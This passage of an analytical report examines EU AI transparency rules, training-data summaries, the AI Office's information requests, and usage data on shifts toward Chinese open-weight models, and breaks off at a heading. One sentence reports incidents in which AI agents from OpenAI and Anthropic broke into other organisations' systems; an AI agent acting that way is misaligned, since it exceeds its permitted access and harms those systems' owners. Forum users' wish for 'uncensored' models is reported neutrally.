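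Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, reported on 3 August that Chinese model developers were collectively absent from the Commission's list and that Lenovo, the computer maker, was the only Chinese company the Commission had singled out. The list confirms this, with no entry for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baidu or Tencent, and with Lenovo under both sections. Several Western companies are also missing, including xAI, Amazon and the image-generator companies Midjourney and Stability AI.

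The commentary suggests that Chinese developers may not have signed the code because doing so and promoting their open weights in Europe might prompt the Chinese government to restrict exports of advanced models. Not signing, however, would bring closer scrutiny from European authorities and less say in how the rules develop. This explanation is informed speculation, since the commentary quotes no Chinese developer on its motives. Ordinary commercial reluctance to take on commitments would explain the American absences, and perhaps the Chinese ones too.

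The code is voluntary, so refusing to sign it does not breach the AI Act. Article 50 applies to a provider in the EU market whether it signs or not. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply. Others must show compliance by other means, which national authorities will assess individually. A company that does not sign may have to explain how its methods differ from those in the code, and it may receive more requests for information.

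A company can also have legitimate reasons not to sign. It must accept all the commitments in a section, so a developer that objects to one technical requirement cannot sign up to the others in that section. Such a company might still mark every image its service produces. A laboratory that publishes only model weights has no marking duty under Article 50, although the Commission still invites model developers to sign Section 1.

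Signing a code is also a poor guide to a company's attitude. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 26 signatories of an earlier code on the duties for general-purpose models, including copyright and safety, while Meta had announced that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A year later, Meta signed the labelling code and Amazon was not on the list. To find out whether a service leaves out the mark, someone would have to generate images or videos with it and test them. Testing Chinese and Western services systematically would be much more useful to the displacement debate than counting signatures.

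### Who published training-data summaries

Even open-source developers must publish summaries of their training data. Compliance with this rule is easier to check because anyone can look for the document. The Commission's template covers the types of data, the large public datasets, the websites crawled and the steps taken to remove illegal content.

For most of the first year, the largest developers published nothing that met the requirement. In December 2025, the advocacy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were releasing new models without even the fairly undemanding summary that the template calls for. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had still found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They assessed the five summaries they could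 review, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for its SmolLM model and the one for the Swiss model Apertus, which earned straight As. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

Small teams that release their models openly had published better summaries than companies with thousands of employees, which counts against the idea that open models are less transparent. The larger companies probably had more to lose, since a detailed list of sources could help a competitor or help a copyright holder sue. They also knew that the Commission could not yet fine them.

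By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 were missing. By that count, about two-thirds of the models that needed a summary had one. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong. The rush around the start of enforcement suggests that the prospect of fines led companies to publish, although a few may have been preparing their summaries anyway.

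AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. None named the specific websites it had crawled itself. The researchers often had trouble finding the summaries, and OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from the model's other documentation. The grades reflect the researchers' own reading of the law, and the Commission may be more lenient.

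The table sets the findings for some well-known developers beside their position on the labelling code.

| Developer | Signed Section 1 of the labelling code | Training-data summary found by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | For some models: GPT-5.6 Luna but not GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google | Yes | Yes, with one document for a broad family of models |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with separate documents for different models |
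| Mistral | Yes | Yes, but without naming its crawlers |
| xAI | No | Yes, for Grok |
| MiniMax | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi, Huawei | No | None found |

The researchers could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Cerqueira Da Costa likewise writes that only 12% of Chinese open-source models disclose basic information about their training data, although 97% use permissive licences and 88% are accessible in the EU. He doesn't explain how he arrived at these figures, so they are best treated as rough.

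He argues that the gap exists because the EU usually gets foreign companies to follow its rules by threatening their access to European customers, and a developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose. He cites the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five European data protection regulators. The argument is plausible for a small laboratory with no European business. It fits Alibaba less well, because Alibaba sells cloud services and has European business to lose. Huxiu mentions that Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba's cloud division and built Alibaba's Qwen models into its own industrial software.

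Secrecy about training data is also common outside China. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates developers on how much they reveal, found that companies generally did badly on data. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category for basic information about the model itself.

The missing summaries matter less for displacement than the gap between Chinese and Western developers might suggest, because risky users have no reason to care about them. They harm other people, such as an author who cannot tell whether a company used her books. The gap would matter to risky users if developers who ignore the disclosure duty also ignored the labelling duties, but nobody has yet published a comparison that would show whether they do.

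### The first information requests

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He adds that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

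Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, including how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. She said a second group of more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

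The Commission did not name the recipients, but a spokesman said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Since the AI Office targeted companies without summaries, and nearly all the large Chinese developers lacked one, some of those developers were probably among the recipients. Whether they replied would show how far the Act reaches in practice, but neither the Commission nor the companies have said.

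The EU AI Office sent information requests to the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. It is not clear whether these requests were part of the August batch or came later. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

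A request comes before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not responding. It can also evaluate models itself, and fines for breaking the underlying rules can reach 3% of annual turnover. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on 16 November about its enforcement work. No fine or formal investigation appears to have followed by early December.

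That is not unusually slow. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect and later pursued TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The unit that evaluates AI models also had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). At this pace, the first real test of whether a developer would rather leave Europe than disclose more is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

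## Usage records: the growth of open-weight models and four sudden changes at AI services

Few AI developers have withdrawn models from Europe, but many of their customers have begun using other companies' models. The best public record of this comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to more than 400 models through one account and passes each request to the model they choose. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill a model's work.

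### The shift on OpenRouter

The combined share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*, which summarises a report by the news agency AFP. Chinese companies gained much of the share they lost. DeepSeek's share rose from around 9% in January to nearly 20% in July, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). At the start of the year, Chinese models processed less than half as many tokens as American ones. In the last week of June they processed 25 trillion, 78% more than American models, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, first published in Nikkei Asia.

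Quartz (2026), drawing on CNBC, reports that American companies sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week from 8 February, with a peak of 46%. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models had 4.5% of token traffic. The investor Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, puts the share among American firms at 58% by mid-July.

The ranking of individual models still changes from month to month. According to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), the most used model in mid-September was American, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the next four were Chinese. By early November a DeepSeek model was far ahead of the rest.

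A second service of the same kind saw a similar change. Vercel (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from a ninth of its tokens in April to nearly a third by early summer, at about a tenth of the average price per token. Those figures imply that open-weight models accounted for only about 3% of what customers spent.

The shift looks even smaller in spending records. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks what its American business customers pay for. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published by Ramp, reports that among the businesses that spent money on AI, the share using platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models, among others, rose from 4.5% in January to 6.4% in August. The share using open-weight models may be lower, because these platforms also sell access to closed models, but Ramp could also miss firms that run downloaded weights on their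 own servers.

The firms that do use these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 at the median business that buys AI, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Of these firms, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, and they mostly added cheap models to expensive ones. A small group of companies that runs AI agents all day can substantially change token usage figures even if few customers leave their existing providers.

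### Why customers switched

The trend has better explanations than transparency rules. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so a critic of the rules could read the trend as displacement on a huge scale, but that would be correct only if the rules caused it.

Price is the most obvious explanation. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones, and the gap between individual models can be wider. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). The start-up Lindy moved all its requests from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and expects to save millions of dollars. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to two Chinese models, and its chief executive says this and other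 steps cut its AI bill nearly in half.

The saving on a finished task is smaller than the price per token suggests. *Quantitative Analysis*, an unsigned article on the June data, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uses 16,000. A model that costs 80% less per token but uses 2.6 times as many tokens cuts the total cost by slightly less than half.

Low prices alone also cannot explain the timing. DeepSeek was already famous for them in January 2025, but Chinese models made up only a small share of use on OpenRouter for months afterwards. By 2026 the models had improved. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated in May that they trailed the best American models by about eight months. On one benchmark for AI agents, GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage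 point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at about a fifth of the price. A model eight months behind is probably good enough for sorting invoices, and customers interviewed by the Associated Press said much the same about their own work in ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026).

Meanwhile, American models were becoming more expensive to use. Vercel's customers paid almost 20% more per token in May than in April. Prices have fallen since the spring, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 around September, according to Ramp's index of effective prices. If price is the main cause of the movement towards Chinese models, that movement should slow as the price gap narrows.

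Some companies choose open-weight models because they want more control. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that open weights let a business train a model further on its own material and be more certain that nobody uses its data to build a competing product. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document review that it used to run on Claude, and the legal software company Harvey built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. This motive overlaps with dislike of logging, because a law firm may not want another company to hold its documents. But the firm would have that concern whether or not any law required logs.

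The timing of the shift does not match the transparency rules well. Of the rules described above, only California's SB 53 began to apply shortly before the shift, in January 2026, and it changed nothing that a developer choosing a model would notice. The EU's labelling duties started on 2 August, after most of the shift had happened. Comparing European and American traffic before and after that date would be a reasonable test of whether labels led anyone to switch models, but the published rankings do not allow this comparison.

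### What token counts leave out

Even if a rule had caused part of the trend, OpenRouter's charts could not show how much risky use moved. OpenRouter warns that its rankings cover only the traffic it handles, and that token totals do not measure users, requests or spending.

A model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of the work. If customers split their tasks equally between GPT-5.5, which uses 16,000 tokens a task, and GLM-5.2, which uses 42,000, GLM-5.2 would have 72% of the tokens while doing half the work. Real data show similar gaps. In early November, Tencent's Hy4 processed more tokens in a week than any American model, yet Tencent received only 2.3% of text requests. Google received 13.6% of requests but had no model in the top ten by tokens, according to a copy of the rankings from OpenRouter. Shares of spending differ too. Minevich cites an estimate that Anthropic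 has about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the money.

Free offers inflate the counts further. In the rankings from early April, the second most used model was a free version of StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash. A developer testing a free model counts as much in these rankings as a paying business that uses the same number of tokens.

Risky use would be almost invisible in totals of this size. A request for help with a fraudulent message might take 1,000 tokens, so a million such requests would use a billion tokens, or 0.003% of the 32 trillion that *Quantitative Analysis* counted in the last full week of June. The total could therefore rise or fall by several trillion without showing whether fraud had moved. OpenRouter also leaves out requests that users or apps keep private, and people making risky requests have more reason than most to choose that setting.

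Someone who uses an open-weight model through OpenRouter has not necessarily escaped oversight either, since OpenRouter and the model's host could both keep records. The use that worries critics most happens on private computers and never appears in the rankings. The rankings therefore omit most of the use that nobody can supervise, while including a lot of ordinary business on hosts that could be supervised.

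Sudden changes at a service may be more informative than a slow trend, because researchers can compare use just before and just after. People arguing about displacement cite four such changes between 2023 and 2026, though none was purely a transparency rule.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. ChatGPT became available again in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

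Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for signs that Italians were getting around the ban. They used a form of synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in Italy without the ban from data on EU countries that didn't have one. Their first measure was Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, the search measure was 52.2 points higher than the estimate, and over the working week it averaged 20.6 points higher. Google scales this measure to each country and period, so the points are not percentages of all Italian searches.

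Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, software that hides a user's location by passing traffic through a series of other computers. Use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed, but use of Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for firewalls to identify, rose by roughly 9% over the week. The number of people may have been small, and some who searched for a VPN may not have gone on to use one. They could not get daily data on VPN use. Still, the jump came immediately after the ban and stood out from other EU countries, so it is fairly good evidence that some people responded within days.

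The study is better known for a productivity finding that no longer stands. The 2023 version, which followed more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, reported that Italian programmers' chance of releasing software fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban. It suggested that they had spent the time looking for ways around the ban. The effect appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and other measures of their output showed no significant change.

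In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that version with an analysis of more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison countries. They found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and the quality of their work improved, possibly because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as closing bug reports. The results for VPN searches and Tor did not change, but the 2024 version describes them more cautiously, as "tentative evidence".

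The ban took the service away, whereas a label or a log leaves people free to keep using it. Italians who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT went to some trouble to stay with OpenAI, which could still monitor their requests, so their response was not displacement. The study did not measure whether anyone moved to a downloaded model, and few of those came close to ChatGPT in April 2023. It shows that some people will quickly get around a barrier to a service they value, but it is weak evidence of whether they would abandon that service over a notice.

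### The order to keep ChatGPT logs, 2025

The closest thing to a logging duty for an ordinary chatbot came from a copyright case. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers suing the company wanted it as evidence. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it, but now had to keep such conversations from free and most paid consumer accounts. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or business customers with a zero-retention agreement. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025.

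The order should have been a good test of whether logging drives people away. It applied to a service with hundreds of millions of users, attracted wide press coverage and mattered most to people who deleted their conversations, some of whom presumably had something to hide.

The public figures show no sign of departures. OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, 700 million in early August and more than 800 million in October. A large exodus would have been hard to miss, but these totals would not reveal the loss of a thousand determined criminals, or even of a million users, because of the order. A million users would have been about 0.14% of the August total, and new users would have replaced them within days.

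The order was also milder than a permanent logging law in some ways. It was temporary, applied to one company, and was meant to settle a copyright dispute, so fraudsters had little reason to think anyone would search the saved chats for fraud. Many users probably never heard of it. But it required logs of ordinary chatbot conversations, which the AI Act does not.

OpenAI could learn much more from its own records. It could check whether activity fell more after the order among people who regularly deleted conversations than among similar people who never did. It could also check whether business customers with zero-retention agreements, who were exempt, behaved differently. No such analysis seems to be public.

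### Anthropic's identity checks, 2026

Anthropic introduced identity checks for some users of Claude in April 2026 and further checks in July. These were company measures that disclosed nothing to the public, so they are evidence about the effects of transparency rules only by analogy. An identity check is also a heavier burden than a log because it attaches a legal name to the log's contents, and a user who accepts monitoring under a pseudonym might well refuse to show a passport.

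Public usage records do not separate people who faced a check from everyone else, so claims that the checks drove users away rely on individual accounts. These can show that someone left and why, but not how many people left or where they went. Someone who posts on a forum about cancelling a subscription may return a month later, and people with criminal plans are unlikely to post about leaving.

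The closest available data, from Ramp, show no fall. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and to 43.8% in August. But Ramp counts only firms. A firm keeps its subscription even if one employee objects to a check, and the data exclude individuals who cancel personal accounts.

OpenRouter's figures are no better for this purpose, because its customers can reach Claude through an OpenRouter account and so might never face a check that applies to Anthropic's own accounts. Someone who moved there to avoid the check would disappear from Anthropic's subscriber numbers and appear in OpenRouter's figures as a new Claude user. Anthropic could settle the question by comparing people it asked for identification with similar people it did not ask. Until it publishes such a comparison, the episode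 is weak evidence for either side.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The last case has the best data. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop offering that model and the related Mythos 5 to anyone who was not a US national (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. Checking every customer's eligibility would have been complicated, so Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

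Many commentators concluded that the order had pushed customers to China. The figures behind this view come largely from *Quantitative Analysis*, which used OpenRouter's daily data to calculate weekly shares for eight companies.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change from 9–15 June, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
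| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Sum of the eight | 99.8% | 99.9% | 95.2% | −4.7 |

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points between the week of the order and the end of the month, while Z.ai's rose from nothing to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai's GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

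The table has several problems. It shows eight companies with almost all the traffic in the first two weeks, which cannot be right because OpenRouter carries models from far more companies than that. The calculation must have left the others out, at least in those weeks. If we divide by the eight companies' total in every week, Anthropic's share falls from 20.7% to 18.5%, or 2.2 points.

Z.ai's zeros are also wrong. The article's own daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the weekly total. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) explains that OpenRouter's chart lists only the nine largest companies each week and groups the rest as "Others", so a company in tenth place appears as zero. This probably happened to Z.ai. Its gain was still large, but its share started between 1% and 2%.

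Other figures based on OpenRouter's data confirm that the levels are approximate. Nikkei Asia puts DeepSeek's share for June at 19%, well below the 22% to 29% in the table. Its totals for Chinese and American models in the last week of June add up to about 39 trillion tokens, compared with 32 trillion in the article. Part of the gap is due to the article's total including only the text users send, while OpenRouter's rankings also include the text models write.

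The choice of weeks matters even more, because Fable 5 came out at the start of the second week and the comparison therefore begins at a temporary peak. Anthropic's traffic was about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch, 5.95 trillion in launch week and 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. After the withdrawal, traffic was about 5% below the peak but still more than a fifth above its level before the launch. Anthropic's share fell mainly because other companies grew faster.

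Daily figures suggest that Z.ai's growth came mainly from the release of a new model, GLM-5.2, rather than from the loss of Fable 5. Customers who lost Fable 5 on Friday 12 June could have moved to GLM-5.1 at once, but GLM traffic was lower than usual on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, at 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday 16 June, when by the article's dating Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when the company published the weights. The order may have increased the new model's appeal, but the model was cheap, performed nearly as well as the leading American ones and would surely have attracted attention in any month.

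Chinese models were also ahead long before the order. A copy of OpenRouter's rankings from early April shows that the four most used models came from Xiaomi, StepFun, MiniMax and DeepSeek, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fifth. In the first week of June, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined share of 33% in the table above, the same as the June figure in AFP's report. The fall from 55% was therefore essentially complete before the government acted.

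Nikkei Asia nevertheless blames the order for the surge in June, arguing that it made American services look unreliable. The comment it quotes from OpenRouter mentions only cost. Ramp's data are evidence against a general move away from Anthropic, since the share of American businesses paying the company rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%. OpenAI's share on OpenRouter also rose that month, even though the government had asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

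Removing Fable 5 moved only two or three points of traffic. But the model had been available for just three days, so few customers depended on it, and those who did could use Anthropic's older models instead. Even in July, after it returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic. A longer withdrawal of a model that customers had built into their products could have had a much larger effect. The episode therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of a label, even if a label moves less traffic than a removal.

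The order may have had a slower effect that doesn't appear in weekly shares. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* reports that a co-founder of Stems Labs, a music start-up, told AFP that losing Fable 5 made him take open models seriously as an alternative. A business that fears another sudden withdrawal has a sound reason to keep a copy of an open model's weights. Labels and logs don't create that reason, because the model remains available.

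## Surveys, interviews and experiments: why users avoid logs and labels

Usage records show where traffic went but rarely why, so to learn the reasons, researchers have to read what users write, interview them or run experiments. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines what users write on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines.

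### Why people run models at home

The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to sort the posts into 56 topics. They kept 23 relevant topics and selected the posts with the most comments, and one researcher read and coded the discussions. The paper gives the final sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. Either sample would be enough to identify kinds of motive, but not to estimate how common each one is, particularly since heavily discussed posts are unlikely to be typical.

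Members gave four main reasons for using open-weight models. Some wanted reliability, because companies had changed their models without warning and broken the members' software. Others wanted privacy, including one who used a model in therapy work and had to protect patients. Some wanted to save money. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 at the cheapest commercial provider. Many resented refusals. They wanted "uncensored" models for horror stories or erotic role-play and considered the safety filters of commercial chatbots paternalistic.

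Privacy is the only motive that has much to do with transparency rules, and even members who cited it objected to a company holding their data at all, whether or not a law required logging. Labels could hardly have been a motive, since the posts end a year and a half before the EU's labelling duties began.

The members also described what keeps people on commercial services. One called installation "a usability nightmare". Open models were generally weaker, especially in languages other than English, and commercial services handled very long documents more cheaply. One member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's models. These obstacles have probably shrunk since January 2025 because open-weight models have improved so much, so the study may understate how easily someone could leave today.

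Forum members made a prediction that resembles the displacement argument. They discussed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and thought its "kill switch" requirement was incompatible with open models. If models disappeared from trusted sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, they expected a black market to form, with less secure ways of distributing files. These members are self-selected enthusiasts who have a stake in open models and, according to the researchers, see little risk in their misuse. Their prediction also concerns restrictions on models, not transparency rules. They were partly worried about the danger to downloaders, who would have to trust "things from a random torrent", and that danger might deter some people from downloading the models.

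### Privacy worries and what people do about them

Most people on r/LocalLLaMA had already chosen local models, so it is more useful to study the effects of logging by looking at what ordinary chatbot users do when they worry about records.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above emails and below phone calls. On average, respondents doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health, so at least 29% both considered chatbot conversations sensitive and had discussed their health in them.

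The survey can't rule out that privacy worries change behaviour, because it recruited only people who still used ChatGPT and so missed anyone who had already left over privacy. It also included no questions about switching.

The survey included an experiment. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate this was on a 100-point scale. The scenarios varied at random in seven details, such as the recipient, its purpose and whether the user had agreed. Compared with collection with consent, collection without the user's knowledge scored about four points lower, while collection that users knew about but had not agreed to scored about the same. If this carries over to logging duties, telling users about a log may cause less offence than keeping one secretly, though the effects were small and respondents disliked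 most of the scenarios.

The recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China) made no detectable difference to how respondents judged transfers of their ChatGPT data. That is mildly worrying for a regulator, because it suggests that distrust of foreign companies may not stop Americans from trying a foreign service. But people might think about location differently when choosing a chatbot than when judging a data transfer.

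Some people do switch services because of privacy. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. All 18 gave interviews, eight kept a diary for four weeks, and some took part in focus groups or final interviews. Most knew about the privacy risks but kept using the chatbots, often because they could not afford therapy or did not want to burden friends. Several chose Claude over ChatGPT because they preferred Anthropic's privacy promises, and others used temporary chats or a service that needed no account. People who knew more about data practices were not reliably more careful.

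A privacy-minded user can make the switch to Claude in a few minutes, but it is not displacement to an unregulated model, because Anthropic has the same legal duties as OpenAI. A sample of 18 cannot show how often people go further and install a model at home, but it does show that people who dislike one company's records may still choose a regulated model.

Users can also stay and reveal less. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students office-style tasks, such as drafting emails, on an imitation of ChatGPT, without telling them the study was about privacy. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for the personal details they contained. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing details such as names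 or addresses, offering to remove, blur or fake them. The students did most of their protecting of personal details in this session, and some also edited details by hand.

The panel came second for everyone, so practice may explain part of the change. It also made protection easy, which a bare notice about logging would not do. Still, typing in false details would weaken a logging duty much as removing a watermark weakens a labelling duty, without anyone leaving the service. (Larger studies of surveillance have looked at this kind of self-restraint outside chatbots.)

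People can still worry about privacy when they run a model locally. Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, asked four researchers to analyse an interview transcript with an open-weight model designed to run on the user's own device. Three of the four remained concerned about data collection, and one wondered whether the model might contain malicious code. Four people are far too few for a general conclusion, but their doubts make sense because a user without technical training cannot easily check what downloaded software does.

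Organisations may switch to open models more readily than individuals. Tran and colleagues cite research on medical, journalistic and fact-checking organisations that adopted open models to protect clients' or patients' data. A hospital, unlike most individuals, has a legal duty of confidentiality and technical staff. This fits the possibility, raised earlier, that logs would mostly drive away low-risk users.

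### The trust penalty for disclosed AI use

Users who worry about labels usually worry about other people's opinions. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge someone who admits to using AI. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants consistently placed less trust in professors, managers, artists and investment funds that disclosed AI use than in those that did not.

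Disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so people do not seem to excuse someone because a rule required the label. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Disclosure reduced trust less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, though it still reduced it.

In a follow-up reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and reading the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. The first group trusted him less, by a little under half a standard deviation. They also saw his behaviour as less typical, and him as less committed and less authentic. Their further experiment produced the same pattern. However, a dismissal letter is a harsh test, and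 people might care much less about an AI-written delivery notice.

The same two researchers ran all of these experiments, so other teams' results carry extra weight. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews studies that found similar penalties for news and credibility but mixed results in advertising, all with American, Dutch and British participants. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers trusted news articles less if labelled as AI-written, even though they rated the articles accurate and fair. Carney, Riveros and Tully combined TikTok data with six experiments and found that labelled AI content attracted less engagement, according to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants.

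People will even pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, gave each of 491 British participants 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on destroying someone else's £1 bonus. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus. The other person had earned it by counting emojis in pictures, with or without help from AI. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had used AI for every picture. Players in games like this sometimes destroy money without any grievance, so the 36% can't all be counted as a penalty for using AI, but participants destroyed more when the other person had used AI more.

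In that experiment, denying AI use did not restore trust. Participants destroyed more money when someone only said they had not used AI than when participants could see that the person had not used it. If readers suspect AI use everywhere, authors gain less from leaving a document unlabeled than the trust penalty alone would suggest.

The penalty is not universal. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they knew how AI had been involved. Without that information, they searched the text for words that sounded like AI. Many of the experts already favoured disclosure, so they are an unusual audience, but their reaction may become more common as AI use becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge in the University of Arizona's *being honest about using ai work makes people trust you less* that they do not know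 whether the penalty will fade.

### From a trust penalty to hiding

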